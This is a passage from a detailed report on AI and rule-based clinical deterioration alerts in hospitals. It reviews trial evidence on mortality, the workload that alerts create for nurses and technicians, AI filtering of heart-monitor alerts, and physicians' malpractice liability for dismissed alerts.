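Those 17 or so deaths would also be less than a third of the total difference of about 56 deaths between the groups, so most of the apparent benefit must have come from fewer deaths from other causes. That is possible, because a high-risk ECG in the control group also predicted death from cancer and sepsis. The alert seems to have worked as a general sign of serious illness, and intensive care may have offered little to some of the people it flagged, such as those dying of cancer. Several of the researchers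 could profit from the algorithm, which their institution has licensed to a computer manufacturer.

### Smaller trials have been less encouraging

Yin and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of surveillance outside intensive care and found 28. Their main analysis of deaths used six of these, with 13,716 observations. It left out both CONCERN, which included intensive care units, and the Taiwanese trial.

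Only two of the six studies tested predictive models. Together they gave an odds ratio of 1.22 for death (interval 0.61 to 2.31) and 0.95 for transfer to intensive care (interval 0.58 to 1.52). The models might have cut the odds of death by more than a third or more than doubled them. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these estimates as very low and say the results do not show that the technology is ineffective.

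One of the two trials, CoMET, had a flaw that may have made the software look worse than it was. It compared beds where staff could see a risk display with beds where they could not. Clinicians evidently thought the display was useful, because they tended to move the patients they thought were sickest to the beds that had it. That alone could explain more deaths in those beds.

### One score, opposite effects on emergency calls

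Two American studies of the Epic Deterioration Index show that it is hard to judge a warning by the interventions that follow. At Stanford, a high score brought the nurse and physician together at the bedside. Gallo and colleagues estimated that these alerts cut escalations (rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points for patients scoring near the alert threshold.

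RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected the same score directly to its rapid response teams. NEJM AI published a study of the system in July 2026, which Healthcare Innovation covered in *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. The study included 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Pennic (2026) defines high risk as a score above 60 in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of these patients who had a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

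The New Jersey hospitals intended their system to increase rapid response calls, but Stanford's measure counts those calls as escalations, so by that measure the system made things worse. At Stanford, the bedside meeting may have replaced some emergency calls by doing much the same job, so part of the reduction in escalations there could reflect a change in who responded rather than healthier patients.

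Deaths among high-risk patients in New Jersey fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences between patients. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which suggests most of the extra calls ended with treatment or reassurance on the ward. If the system caused the entire drop in deaths, it prevented about one death for every four extra calls.

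The alerts may not account for the whole fall in deaths. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but about a quarter of that apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for measured differences. As in any before-and-after study, unrecorded differences or other improvements in care could account for some of the rest. The hospitals also trained staff as they introduced the alerts, and the researchers think the training, the alerts and the automatic calls worked together.

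The study also looked only at patients with high scores, which depend partly on nursing assessments and vital signs that staff enter. If trained staff recorded these more often, more patients with brief or mild problems might have crossed the threshold. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if nobody's chances improved, much as overdiagnosis can make a sepsis alert look better than it is. Comparing deaths among all admitted patients, before and after, would avoid this problem.

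### CHARTwatch and the Korean studies

The case for CHARTwatch, a Toronto system, has similar gaps. Its reported 26% fall in deaths became much less certain after comparison with other wards. University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* covers 9,626 general medical patients before the launch and 4,023 afterwards. Deaths outside palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, fell from 2.1% of the first group to 1.6% of the second.

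The software rated 17% of the earlier patients as high-risk at some point but only 12% of the later ones. Better care might have kept some of the later patients from getting so ill. A simpler explanation is that they were healthier to begin with, since the alerts go out for patients who are already at high risk. The researchers tried to adjust for differences between the groups, but with a gap this large, the result depends heavily on how well the adjustment worked.

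Counting only deaths outside palliative care was sensible, because the system aims to prevent unexpected deaths. But a warning may also lead a doctor and a dying patient to choose comfort care sooner. The count then excludes that death, even though the patient lived no longer. Earlier comfort care could still be a good outcome, and it would mean fewer interventions.

South Korean researchers have studied software that predicts cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. Three hospitals introduced it at different times, which makes it easier to separate the software's effect from changes that affected all three. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths across 164,761 admissions. The researchers also examined changes in care directives, which matter here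 because when a patient has declined resuscitation, staff do not usually attempt it or record a cardiac arrest.

A second Korean study had a weaker design. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 patients who triggered an alert and compared those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. This comparison has the same weakness as the main TREWS result, because staff chose which patients to see. Timing may also have skewed it, since a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond to the alert would be counted in the second group and make that group look worse.

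A randomised trial in Korea may provide better evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published its protocol in October as *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The trial will use a stepped-wedge design, as the SCREEN sepsis trial did.

### When correct alerts did not help

The main warning case is a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (BMJ, 2021), Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to an alert or no alert. The software used a fixed rule, not AI. When a blood test showed that a patient's creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally remove, had risen enough to meet the standard definition of kidney injury, a pop-up notified clinicians and offered a set of standard orders.

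The alerts made no difference overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The rule that triggered the alert was also the definition of the condition, so false positives in the usual sense cannot explain this, and a more accurate algorithm would not have helped much.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. Among the 765 patients there, that is roughly 27 extra deaths if the two groups were about equal in size.

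The finding deserves attention because the trial randomised patients within each hospital and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap (p = 0.003). But checking results hospital by hospital makes it more likely that a striking one will turn up by chance, and two hospitals cannot represent all non-teaching hospitals. The cause is also unclear. Clinicians who received alerts provided more of some kinds of kidney care, but this did not appear to account for the deaths. Perhaps smaller hospitals had fewer specialists to judge which treatments suited which patients, but the trial did not test that idea.

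The subgroup result is a good reason to track deaths when a hospital switches on an alert, even one that seems harmless, though it does not prove that such alerts kill patients. It also shows that a neutral average across hospitals could hide harm at some of them.

### Does the response explain the results?

The systems differed at least as much in what happened after the alert as in how they made predictions.

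| System | Response to an alert | Type of study | Change in care | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Staff saw a coloured icon and decided for themselves | Randomised trial | More intensive care transfers | Fewer, counting only deaths as a first event |
| Taiwanese ECG alert | Physician received a report and a warning message | Randomised trial | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Fewer |
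| Epic index at Stanford | Nurse and physician met and went through a checklist | Comparison around the alert threshold | Fewer escalations | No significant change |
| Epic index in New Jersey | Rapid response team received an automatic call | Before and after | More team calls, no significant rise in transfers | Fewer |
| CHARTwatch | Senior staff assessed the patient and nurses checked every one to two hours | Before and after, with comparison wards | Closer monitoring | Fewer, but uncertain after comparison with other wards |
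| Kidney injury alert | Clinicians saw a pop-up with a link to standard orders | Randomised trial | More of some kidney care | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |

Alerts may work when a trained person goes to the bedside and fail when they only appear on a screen. The kidney trial and the New Jersey and Toronto results are consistent with this explanation. A doctor who examines the patient can recognise a false alarm before ordering treatment, whereas a pop-up linked to standard orders encourages the same treatment for everyone.

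CONCERN is an exception, because its icon was easy to ignore and required no response, yet it had the largest reduction in deaths of the three randomised trials in the table. Showing the same warning to the whole team may have been enough to start a conversation, or the way the trial counted deaths may have exaggerated the effect. The systems with the most active responses were tested with the weakest study designs, so their good results could be due as much to the design as to the response.

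Kosmidis and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the model and the staff's response to it as a single intervention, because an algorithm has no effect until someone acts on it. That is the right approach for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it doesn't show whether the software is needed, since senior staff could see worrying patients every few hours without it.

Trials could answer that question by using the same response on every ward but choosing patients differently, for example with an AI score on some wards and nurses' judgement on others. Researchers could also keep the software the same and vary the response. Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that directly compared rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring, and they want future trials to compare them with the same clinical response in every group.

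## Do alerts overload the clinicians who must answer them?

Alerts overload some clinicians, but how badly depends on the system and on who answers them. Hospital studies usually count fewer than five alarms per patient per day, but each nurse looks after several patients, and many of the alarms are false. AI filters have cut alerts from implanted heart recorders by roughly 30% to 60%, though researchers have estimated the time this saves instead of measuring it. Nurses and technicians do much of the work of handling alerts, including some that the usual time estimates leave out.

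### What answering an alert involves

Someone who answers an alert may have to read it, check the patient and document the response. Reading can take seconds, but checking takes longer because a nurse has to walk to the bedside or telephone the patient at home. *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation* interviewed staff at Australian heart clinics, who described "invisible" tasks behind each alert from an implanted device. They had to confirm that the alert was accurate, review the patient's earlier alerts and medications, write a report and decide whether to involve a cardiologist.

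Answering alerts can involve more administrative work than patient contact. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* describes a telemonitoring centre where nurses handled 3,646 alerts in a year. They dealt with each patient's alerts for the day together, for a total of 2,101 actions. Of these, 77% were administrative, and in the rest the nurses telephoned or messaged the patient. They adjusted treatment in 150 cases, about one action in fourteen.

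A simple formula gives the daily load:

Minutes of work per day = patients × alerts per patient per day × minutes per alert

*Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports on European clinics that monitor patients through implanted heart recorders, the kind of device tested in LOOP. Each recorder sent 3.0 transmissions a month, or about 0.1 a day, and the researchers allowed 11.3 minutes of staff time per transmission. A clinic with 100 patients would therefore need 100 × 0.1 × 11.3 = 113 minutes a day, including weekends. About 31% of the transmissions were routine scheduled reports, so alerts would take roughly 78 of those minutes.

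### How long does an alert take?

The number of minutes per alert is the least reliable figure in these calculations. In several studies, the 11.3 minutes comes from earlier research that timed staff at work, but a recent trial suggests that many alerts take far less.

In *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders*, Fitzgerald, May and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 Australian patients to remote monitoring or office visits. The recorders did not use AI. Over about a year, staff spent an average of 33 minutes on each remotely monitored patient and 29 on each office patient, a difference that could be due to chance. Remote monitoring cut the typical delay between a heart rhythm problem and its diagnosis from 40 days to none.

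One patient's recorder sent 1,941 transmissions, so the 50 patients in the remote group averaged about 39 or more each. Staff spent 33 minutes per patient, or less than a minute per transmission on average. Fitzgerald and colleagues say staff could dismiss many of the false recordings in a few seconds. Their figure leaves out letters and scheduling, but those tasks probably don't explain a tenfold difference.

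The table compares estimates from four programmes.

| Programme | Staff time per patient per year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recorders in European clinics | 7.1 hours | Published minutes per transmission, plus reprogramming visits |
| Heart recorders in the Australian trial | 33 minutes | Time spent during the trial, without administration |
| Implants that predict worsening heart failure | 1.1 hours | Average time for each task |
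| Telemonitoring centre | 1.2 hours | Assumed 5 minutes per administrative action and 10 per clinical one |

The heart failure figure comes from *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*. The implants combine readings from several sensors into one alert. They produced only about one new alert per patient per year, with weekly reminders while the alert lasted. At that rate, handling the alerts for 1,000 patients would take a little over half of one full-time employee's time.

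Clinics can manage these loads if they have the staff, but the loads add up. Heart device clinics in Australia and New Zealand estimated that remote monitoring took about 30% of their working time, according to *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. Remote monitoring also reduced in-person visits, so not all of that time was extra work.

### Alarms on hospital wards

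*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (Pan, Dowding and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of continuous monitors outside intensive care. Of the 15 studies that counted alarms, 11 found fewer than five per patient per day, a rate the review describes as generally acceptable to clinicians.

A rate of 4.5 alerts per patient per day may still be a lot for a whole ward. A ward with 30 patients would get 135 alerts a day, which would take staff two and a quarter hours at one minute each, or more than eleven hours at five minutes each.

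Most of these alerts may have nothing to do with the patient's health. The wearable chest patch studied in *From perception to response* produced a median of 4.5 alerts per patient per day. Of the 972 alerts, 878 were about the equipment. Two reviewers checked the other 94, which were about vital signs, and judged 33 correct, 41 false and 20 unclear. So only about one alert in thirty pointed to a confirmed problem with the patient, even though the system sent an alert only after a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes.

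More reliable sensors and connections might have prevented the 878 equipment alerts, but better predictions would not have. *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* also reports that technical alarms outnumbered clinical ones by nine to one. Even so, 68% of the staff surveyed said the monitors had been helpful at the time, while 18% said the equipment had disturbed them.

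It is less clear whether monitoring increases nurses' total workload. Pan and colleagues found seven studies that reported less work, three that reported more and five with unclear results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a broader nursing review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Of these, 30 found mainly bad effects, 14 found good ones and four were mixed. Some nurses ignored the alarms or switched them off.

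The two reviews may differ because they measure different things. A wearable monitor can save nurses from taking temperatures and pulses by hand, but its alerts can also interrupt their other work. A nurse could then have less work in total and still find the alerts a nuisance.

The change may also be temporary. In *Remote Monitoring With a Reusable Device Upon Implementation on a Surgical Department*, 30 nurses rated their workload up to four times while their hospital introduced a wearable monitor. Their ratings fell midway but had nearly returned to their starting level by the end.

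Only five of the 35 studies in Pan and colleagues' review used AI alerts. Of those five, two reported less work and one reported more. Three gave a false alert rate, and two of them put it above 40%.

### Do clinicians ignore alerts?

Clinicians leave many alerts unanswered, especially when the alert is easy to miss. In *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (2017), Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues asked 12 clinicians in a Mayo Clinic intensive care unit to reply by email whenever they received a sepsis alert. The clinicians acknowledged 3% of the 148 alerts that appeared as a coloured icon in the electronic record. They acknowledged 51% of the 156 simulated alerts that the researchers sent by text page, typically within two minutes.

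Clinicians who sent no email may still have seen the icon or already known about the sepsis, so the 3% does not mean that they missed the other 97%. But the gap suggests that how an alert reaches people matters. Pages are more intrusive, so a hospital that wants faster answers may have to accept more interruptions. Requiring a response can also help, as the high response rate to TREWS sepsis alerts suggests.

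Researchers often use the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, to measure alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against this, because a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert, such as a duplicate message or a patient who is a known exception.

The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described habits that an override rate would not tell apart. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts. Others recognised a familiar alert by its title or colour and dismissed it immediately. They often found this efficient and not tiring, although they could misread an alert that looked like another. The alerts that consistently tired the doctors were unclear ones that took effort to interpret. Some quickly dismissed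 alerts were still useful reminders.

The doctors objected to repeated and irrelevant alerts, and to several arriving at once, but rarely to the number alone. One doctor had received up to ten while dealing with a single patient. Night shifts and busy ward rounds made the problem worse. When an alert went to a whole team, doctors tended to assume that someone else would handle it. New doctors learned to skip alerts by watching their colleagues.

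Sending fewer alerts might therefore achieve little if the remaining ones still arrive at the wrong moment or go to the wrong person. The doctors gave the example of a reminder about resuscitation plans that appeared when they had opened a patient's record to do something else.

As far as the researchers knew, all of these alerts followed fixed rules. They caution that doctors might accept more accurate AI alerts too readily, or find them more tiring if the information is complex or keeps changing. Doctors seem less likely to accept current sepsis alerts automatically, since most are false. The risk of automatic acceptance would grow as alerts improved, because doctors would have fewer reminders that the software can be wrong.

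### Can AI filter out the unnecessary alerts?

Proponents of AI reply that it can reduce the load by screening the data before anyone sees it, as AHRQ hopes. The best evidence for this comes from implanted heart recorders, which often flag noise or harmless extra beats as a rhythm problem.

Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, compared 6,109 American patients whose recorders had an AI filter with 13,211 whose recorders did not. They counted "non-actionable" alerts, meaning false alarms and repeated messages about known problems. For every 600 patients, the recorders with the filter produced 2,110 of these alerts a year, 58% fewer than the 5,078 from recorders without it.

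Some of that difference may not be due to AI. The filtered recorders were all one Medtronic model, while the others included older Medtronic devices and rival brands. When the comparison was limited to other Medtronic recorders, the reduction was about half. The researchers did not adjust for differences between patients. Medtronic paid the journal's open access fee and employed two of the researchers.

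A Scottish study, *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), counted alerts for the same 445 patients at four hospitals before and after Medtronic's filter came into use. Nearly all the patients had a recorder because of fainting. Staff saw 4,261 alerts in the period before the filter and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41%.

The filter caused only part of that fall. It blocked 1,007 alerts, so staff would have seen 3,516 without it, still 745 fewer than before. The second period may also have been shorter than the first. The paper describes twelve months of monitoring after the filter started on 25 May 2025, but was published on 22 April 2026, less than eleven months later. The filter blocked 29% of alerts, and this share is a safer measure of its effect because it does not depend on comparing the two periods.

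About 31 patients, or 7%, generated more than 90% of the alerts, so staff might save as much time by adjusting those patients' recorders as by filtering everyone's alerts. In the European clinics, staff reprogrammed the recorders of 38% of patients within a year, and these patients' transmissions fell by a median of 57%.

Neither study of the AI filter measured staff time. Katapadi and colleagues multiplied the number of alerts avoided by 11.3 minutes and projected that a clinic with 600 patients would save 559 staff hours a year. At one minute per alert, which is closer to the Australian trial's result, the saving would be about 50 hours. False alerts are the most likely to take only seconds, so removing them may reduce annoyance more than workload.

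A filter can also hide real problems. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that manufacturers' filters for heart recorders removed 42% to 73% of false alerts while keeping 95.6% to 99.4% of true episodes of atrial fibrillation and similar rhythms. The filters would therefore hide 6 to 44 of every 1,000 true episodes from clinicians.

Missing a brief episode in a healthy older person may do little harm, given the doubts about treating such episodes, but missing a long pause between heartbeats in someone who faints could be much more serious because that patient may need a pacemaker. Medtronic's filter kept every true pause in a test on 2,766 recorded episodes, and it always lets through atrial fibrillation that lasts more than an hour and events that coincide with symptoms. But the Scottish researchers did not check what happened to patients whose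 alerts the filter blocked.

Evidence for filtering bedside alarms is weaker. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* describes a simulation in which a neural network produced 38% fewer false alarms than fixed thresholds, with 85% sensitivity. The simulation did not include staff or their responses.

Hospitals can also reduce alarms by monitoring fewer people. *Assessing Telemetry Utilization in Inpatient Care* covers attempts to cut telemetry, the continuous ECG monitoring of patients on ordinary wards. One programme reduced its use by 69% without an increase in deaths or emergencies. Another, at 11 New York hospitals, reduced monitoring time by about 20% per patient, using a pop-up that prompted clinicians to consider whether monitoring was still necessary. The pop-up appeared about 52,000 times, and clinicians cancelled more than 27,900 orders in response, so they will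 act on an alert when the action is simple and saves them work.

### Why Cornwall stopped continuous monitoring

A virtual ward gives people hospital-level care at home while staff monitor them remotely. In Cornwall, in south-west England, virtual ward patients used to take their own readings at agreed times. In August 2023, staff began a trial of a wearable device that sent readings throughout the day, but they stopped using it after a few weeks.

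Lyndon, Viney and Slade (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians and 14 patients for *A service evaluation of virtual wards in Cornwall, UK*. The main problem was that the new readings from the wearable did not work with NEWS2, the score staff used to judge how ill a patient was (a higher score means more serious illness). One clinician said a patient might score nine with the wearable and six with an ordinary check. The patients were already ill, so their usual readings often fell outside the range the score treats as normal.

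Staff had to respond to every alarm between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. One staff member described seeing a patient's oxygen level fall and imagining what might be wrong. When staff phoned, patients were often on the toilet. Clinicians repeated measurements with the old equipment and made extra visits to fix technical faults. Some nurses feared losing their professional registration if they acted on unreliable data.

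Some staff did not want the system removed. Senior nurses liked seeing every patient on one screen because it helped them decide quickly who needed attention first. Another clinician thought the result would have been different if staff had had more time to learn to interpret continuous data. The trial was too short to test that idea, but it shows how a monitor can add work when a hospital connects it to a scoring system designed for another purpose.

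### Who does the work?

Other people often answer alerts before physicians do, which physicians' complaints can obscure. In Katapadi and colleagues' study, technicians dismissed the alerts that needed no action before a clinician saw them, so the AI filter mainly saved technicians' time. In the Australian trial, physicians spent no more time on remote monitoring than on office visits if technicians passed on only the transmissions that concerned them. When physicians handled every transmission and phone call themselves, they spent more time and technicians spent less.

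Funding can affect who reviews the data. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that, at the time of their trial, remote monitoring of heart recorders was publicly funded in the United States but not in Australia or Europe. Clinics without this funding have to pay reviewers themselves, which makes it harder to hire technicians to save physicians' time.

In hospitals, nurses often have to answer the alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that its AI tools support clinicians and leave decisions to care teams. Care teams may still decide on treatment, but under the policy Mitchell described, nurses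 could not choose to skip an evaluation.

Before UC Davis introduced its chest sensor, nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who found the alerts too vague, said managers had few clear answers. She also said nurses were already spotting the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital gave a similar reason for dropping the sensor, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

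An alert can require a lot of work before a physician makes a decision, as it did with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Duke assigned specialised rapid response nurses to watch the software's risk scores and contact the emergency department physician when a patient there appeared to be at risk. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), the nurses had to develop new ways of communicating with physicians to make this work.

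In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied how staff used the system. They call the nurses' efforts "repair work" because the software had disrupted the usual flow of information and authority between nurses and doctors. Nurses who did not normally work in the emergency department were now telling physicians there which patients to worry about. The nurses had to present the score in a way the physicians would accept, while managing the physicians' feelings and their own.

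Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on the research, describes how nurses used what they knew about the team's schedule and asked physicians how they were doing to gauge their mood. The nurses also drew on their own clinical expertise instead of just reading out a number. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often fail to notice or value this labour.

None of the time estimates for heart recorders or telemonitoring includes this work. With Sepsis Watch, a physician may get a brief, well-timed phone call because a nurse has spent time preparing for it. If another hospital bought the software without assigning nurses to that role, its physicians might receive the same predictions as a stream of unwelcome messages.

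The benefit to patients is less certain than the nurses' effort. Duke's managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved sepsis care, but they said so before the pilot's results were public. Elish also co-wrote Sendak, Futoma and colleagues' *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) with members of the Duke team, so she was not a complete outsider. Her account is still good evidence of what the nurses did, since it describes a burden that the system's developers had little reason to emphasise.

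## Are physicians right to fear being sued over an alert?

Physicians are right that a dismissed alert can count against them in court, but there is little sign so far that patients often sue over one. In experiments, people acting as jurors judged doctors more harshly for missing something that software had flagged. No published ruling seems to have depended on a doctor dismissing an alert from AI-based surveillance. Fear of lawsuits may still lead doctors to order needless tests, although nobody appears to have measured how often alerts do this.

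### What a patient would have to prove

Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists four things a patient must prove when suing a doctor for negligence: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the patient was injured, and the breach caused the injury. A breach means care that falls below the standard of care, traditionally what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. A mistake is not negligent if a reasonable doctor could have made it.

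| | Doctor acted on the alert | Doctor dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert was right** | The treatment may cause injury. Would a competent doctor have given it to this patient? | The untreated illness may cause injury. Would a competent doctor have acted, and would that have helped? |
| **Alert was wrong** | A needless test or treatment may cause injury. Would a competent doctor have checked first? | The decision causes no injury, so the patient has no claim. |

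Dismissing a correct alert is the most legally risky of these for the doctor, because the patient may get much worse and the warning is in the record. But a correct alert does not prove that the doctor was negligent. Most sepsis alerts are false, so a doctor who examines a flagged patient, finds no sign of infection and decides to wait may be acting reasonably. A doctor who closes the alert without looking at the patient has a weaker defence.

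A correct alert does not protect a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment. If Adam Hart's dialysis patient had been harmed by the fluids her hospital's sepsis protocol called for, the alert would have been a weak defense.

Overdiagnosis is much harder to sue over than a missed diagnosis, because a patient who bleeds on an anticoagulant after a correct alert can't show that their atrial fibrillation would have stayed harmless. The case is simpler if a doctor dismissed the alert and the patient then had a stroke.

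Staff may also face questions when the software sends no alert. Mello describes a hypothetical nurse whose hospital uses an AI tool to detect sepsis. The tool misses a patient whose vital signs were already unusual because of surgery and other illnesses, and he dies. A court might ask whether the nurse should have watched him more closely, and whether the hospital had told nurses how well the tool worked.

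The American standard of care is also changing. In 2024, the American Law Institute redefined it as the care that similar providers regard as competent, even if common practice falls short. The institute's summaries of the law influence judges but do not bind them. A doctor with alert fatigue who closed a sepsis alert unread could once have argued that this was normal practice on the ward, but that argument may fail under the new definition.

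### The alert as evidence

Hospital software usually logs who did what and when. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, lawyers can demand these logs as well as the medical record, and may use the logs to suggest misconduct or a missed diagnosis. The logs can be inaccurate and may lack the detail to explain what staff were doing. A log might show that a doctor closed an alert after two seconds but not that the doctor had just left the patient's bedside.

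Continuous monitoring enlarges this record. *The Unfinished Ecosystem* points out that somebody could, in principle, have acted on any piece of data a monitor collects. A jury will also look at the alert knowing what happened next, whereas the doctor saw it among many others, most of them false.

Mello advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected the software's output. A short note that the patient had no fever and a normal blood test could be evidence that the doctor considered the warning carefully rather than ignoring it. But writing such a note for every false alert would add to the workload that doctors already complain about.

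### Does a patient's watch create a duty to look?

A doctor who prescribes a heart monitor has to arrange for someone to read the results, but it is less clear what a doctor owes a patient who buys a smartwatch and sends in the data. Sharon Hall, a risk consultant at a malpractice insurer, found no case law on wearables when she wrote *Wearable Device Technology in Health Care* (2024). She thought a duty might exist once the device was part of the patient's plan of care.

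According to similar advice reported by Medscape (2025), the law does not require doctors to act on every bit of data, but they take a risk if they ignore symptoms and wearable alerts together without documenting why. Responsibilities also vary between American states, according to MSMS's *Wearable Medical Devices Give Abundant Data—and Risks*.

The question was still open in July 2026. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Healthcare Brew that it was unresolved whether a doctor would be liable for a wrong diagnosis based on faulty wearable data (*Doctors want to use wearables data. Health, regulatory systems aren't ready*, 2026). Until courts decide, a clinic can reduce the uncertainty by telling patients whether and how often anyone will look at their data, and what to do in an emergency.

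### What patients have actually sued over

Mello and Guha published the best-known search for cases in the New England Journal of Medicine and summarised it in a policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). They screened 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, including some from outside medicine. The medical cases involved software that manages care, software that doctors consult for decisions, or software inside devices.

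The closest case to a lawsuit over an alert was Sampson v. HeartWise (2023), which involved a false reassurance. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence made physicians responsible for the final decision.

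Patients have struggled to win such cases. Mello and Guha found that patients had to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one. It is also hard to prove that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. These obstacles protect developers most, but they also help doctors.

One recent malpractice claim did involve continuous monitoring. The American College of Cardiology's *Failure to Address Cardiac Event Monitor Findings Increases Risk of Death* (2026) describes a patient who developed a dangerously slow heart rhythm during surgery and went home with a heart monitor. The monitor recorded repeated bursts of a fast, potentially dangerous rhythm and another form of heart block. The cardiologist did not review the findings for six weeks, and the clinic's staff then left a voicemail saying nothing had changed. The patient, who had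 already left one appointment because of a long wait, died after a heart attack before the next one.

The monitor was one of several failures. An ultrasound had shown that the patient's heart was pumping very weakly, and nobody acted on that either. A lack of alerts was also part of the problem. The malpractice insurer that analysed the claim advises clinics to sign agreements with monitoring companies so that staff hear about dangerous heart rhythms immediately. The insurer did not publish the outcome of the claim.

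Medical Brief's *Wrong heart monitor data leads to unnecessary surgery for woman* describes another lawsuit, in which Andrea Irwin, a 33-year-old American, is suing ZOLL, the manufacturer of her heart monitor. She alleges that the monitor sent her doctors another patient's data, which led them to implant an unnecessary pacemaker in September 2023. No ruling on her allegations has turned up.

Juries also decide cases about missed deterioration that don't involve AI. In May 2026, an Ohio jury awarded $10 million to the family of a woman who died after hospital treatment, over alleged failures in triage, monitoring and escalation (Neural IT's *Ohio Sepsis Death Verdict Against Good Samaritan Hospital ($10M)*). Crisco (2025) reports that a Georgia jury cleared a hospital doctor in September 2025 over a patient's death from sepsis. Neither account mentions an AI alert, though one would expect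 alerts to appear as evidence in cases like these.

Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* cites internal insurer data showing that claims involving AI tools rose 14% between 2022 and 2024. Without the number of claims or the growth in AI use, the increase doesn't show whether the risk per patient went up or down.

Most malpractice claims fail. The American Medical Association cites a study of 6,779 claims from American emergency departments and urgent care clinics, in which patients withdrew or courts dismissed 66% of the claims. Only 7.6% went to trial, and doctors and hospitals won 93% of those trials. They lost about 38, or one for every 180 claims. Many of the other claims presumably ended in settlements, and even a doctor who wins may spend years defending a case.

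### Would jurors blame a doctor who overruled the software?

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. The study closest to a dismissed alert, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, appeared in NEJM AI in May 2025. Two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

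| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When they learned that half of the AI's alerts were wrong, this increase disappeared in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case it shrank by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Bernstein told Garris (2025), for *Fault Lines*, that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict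 it.

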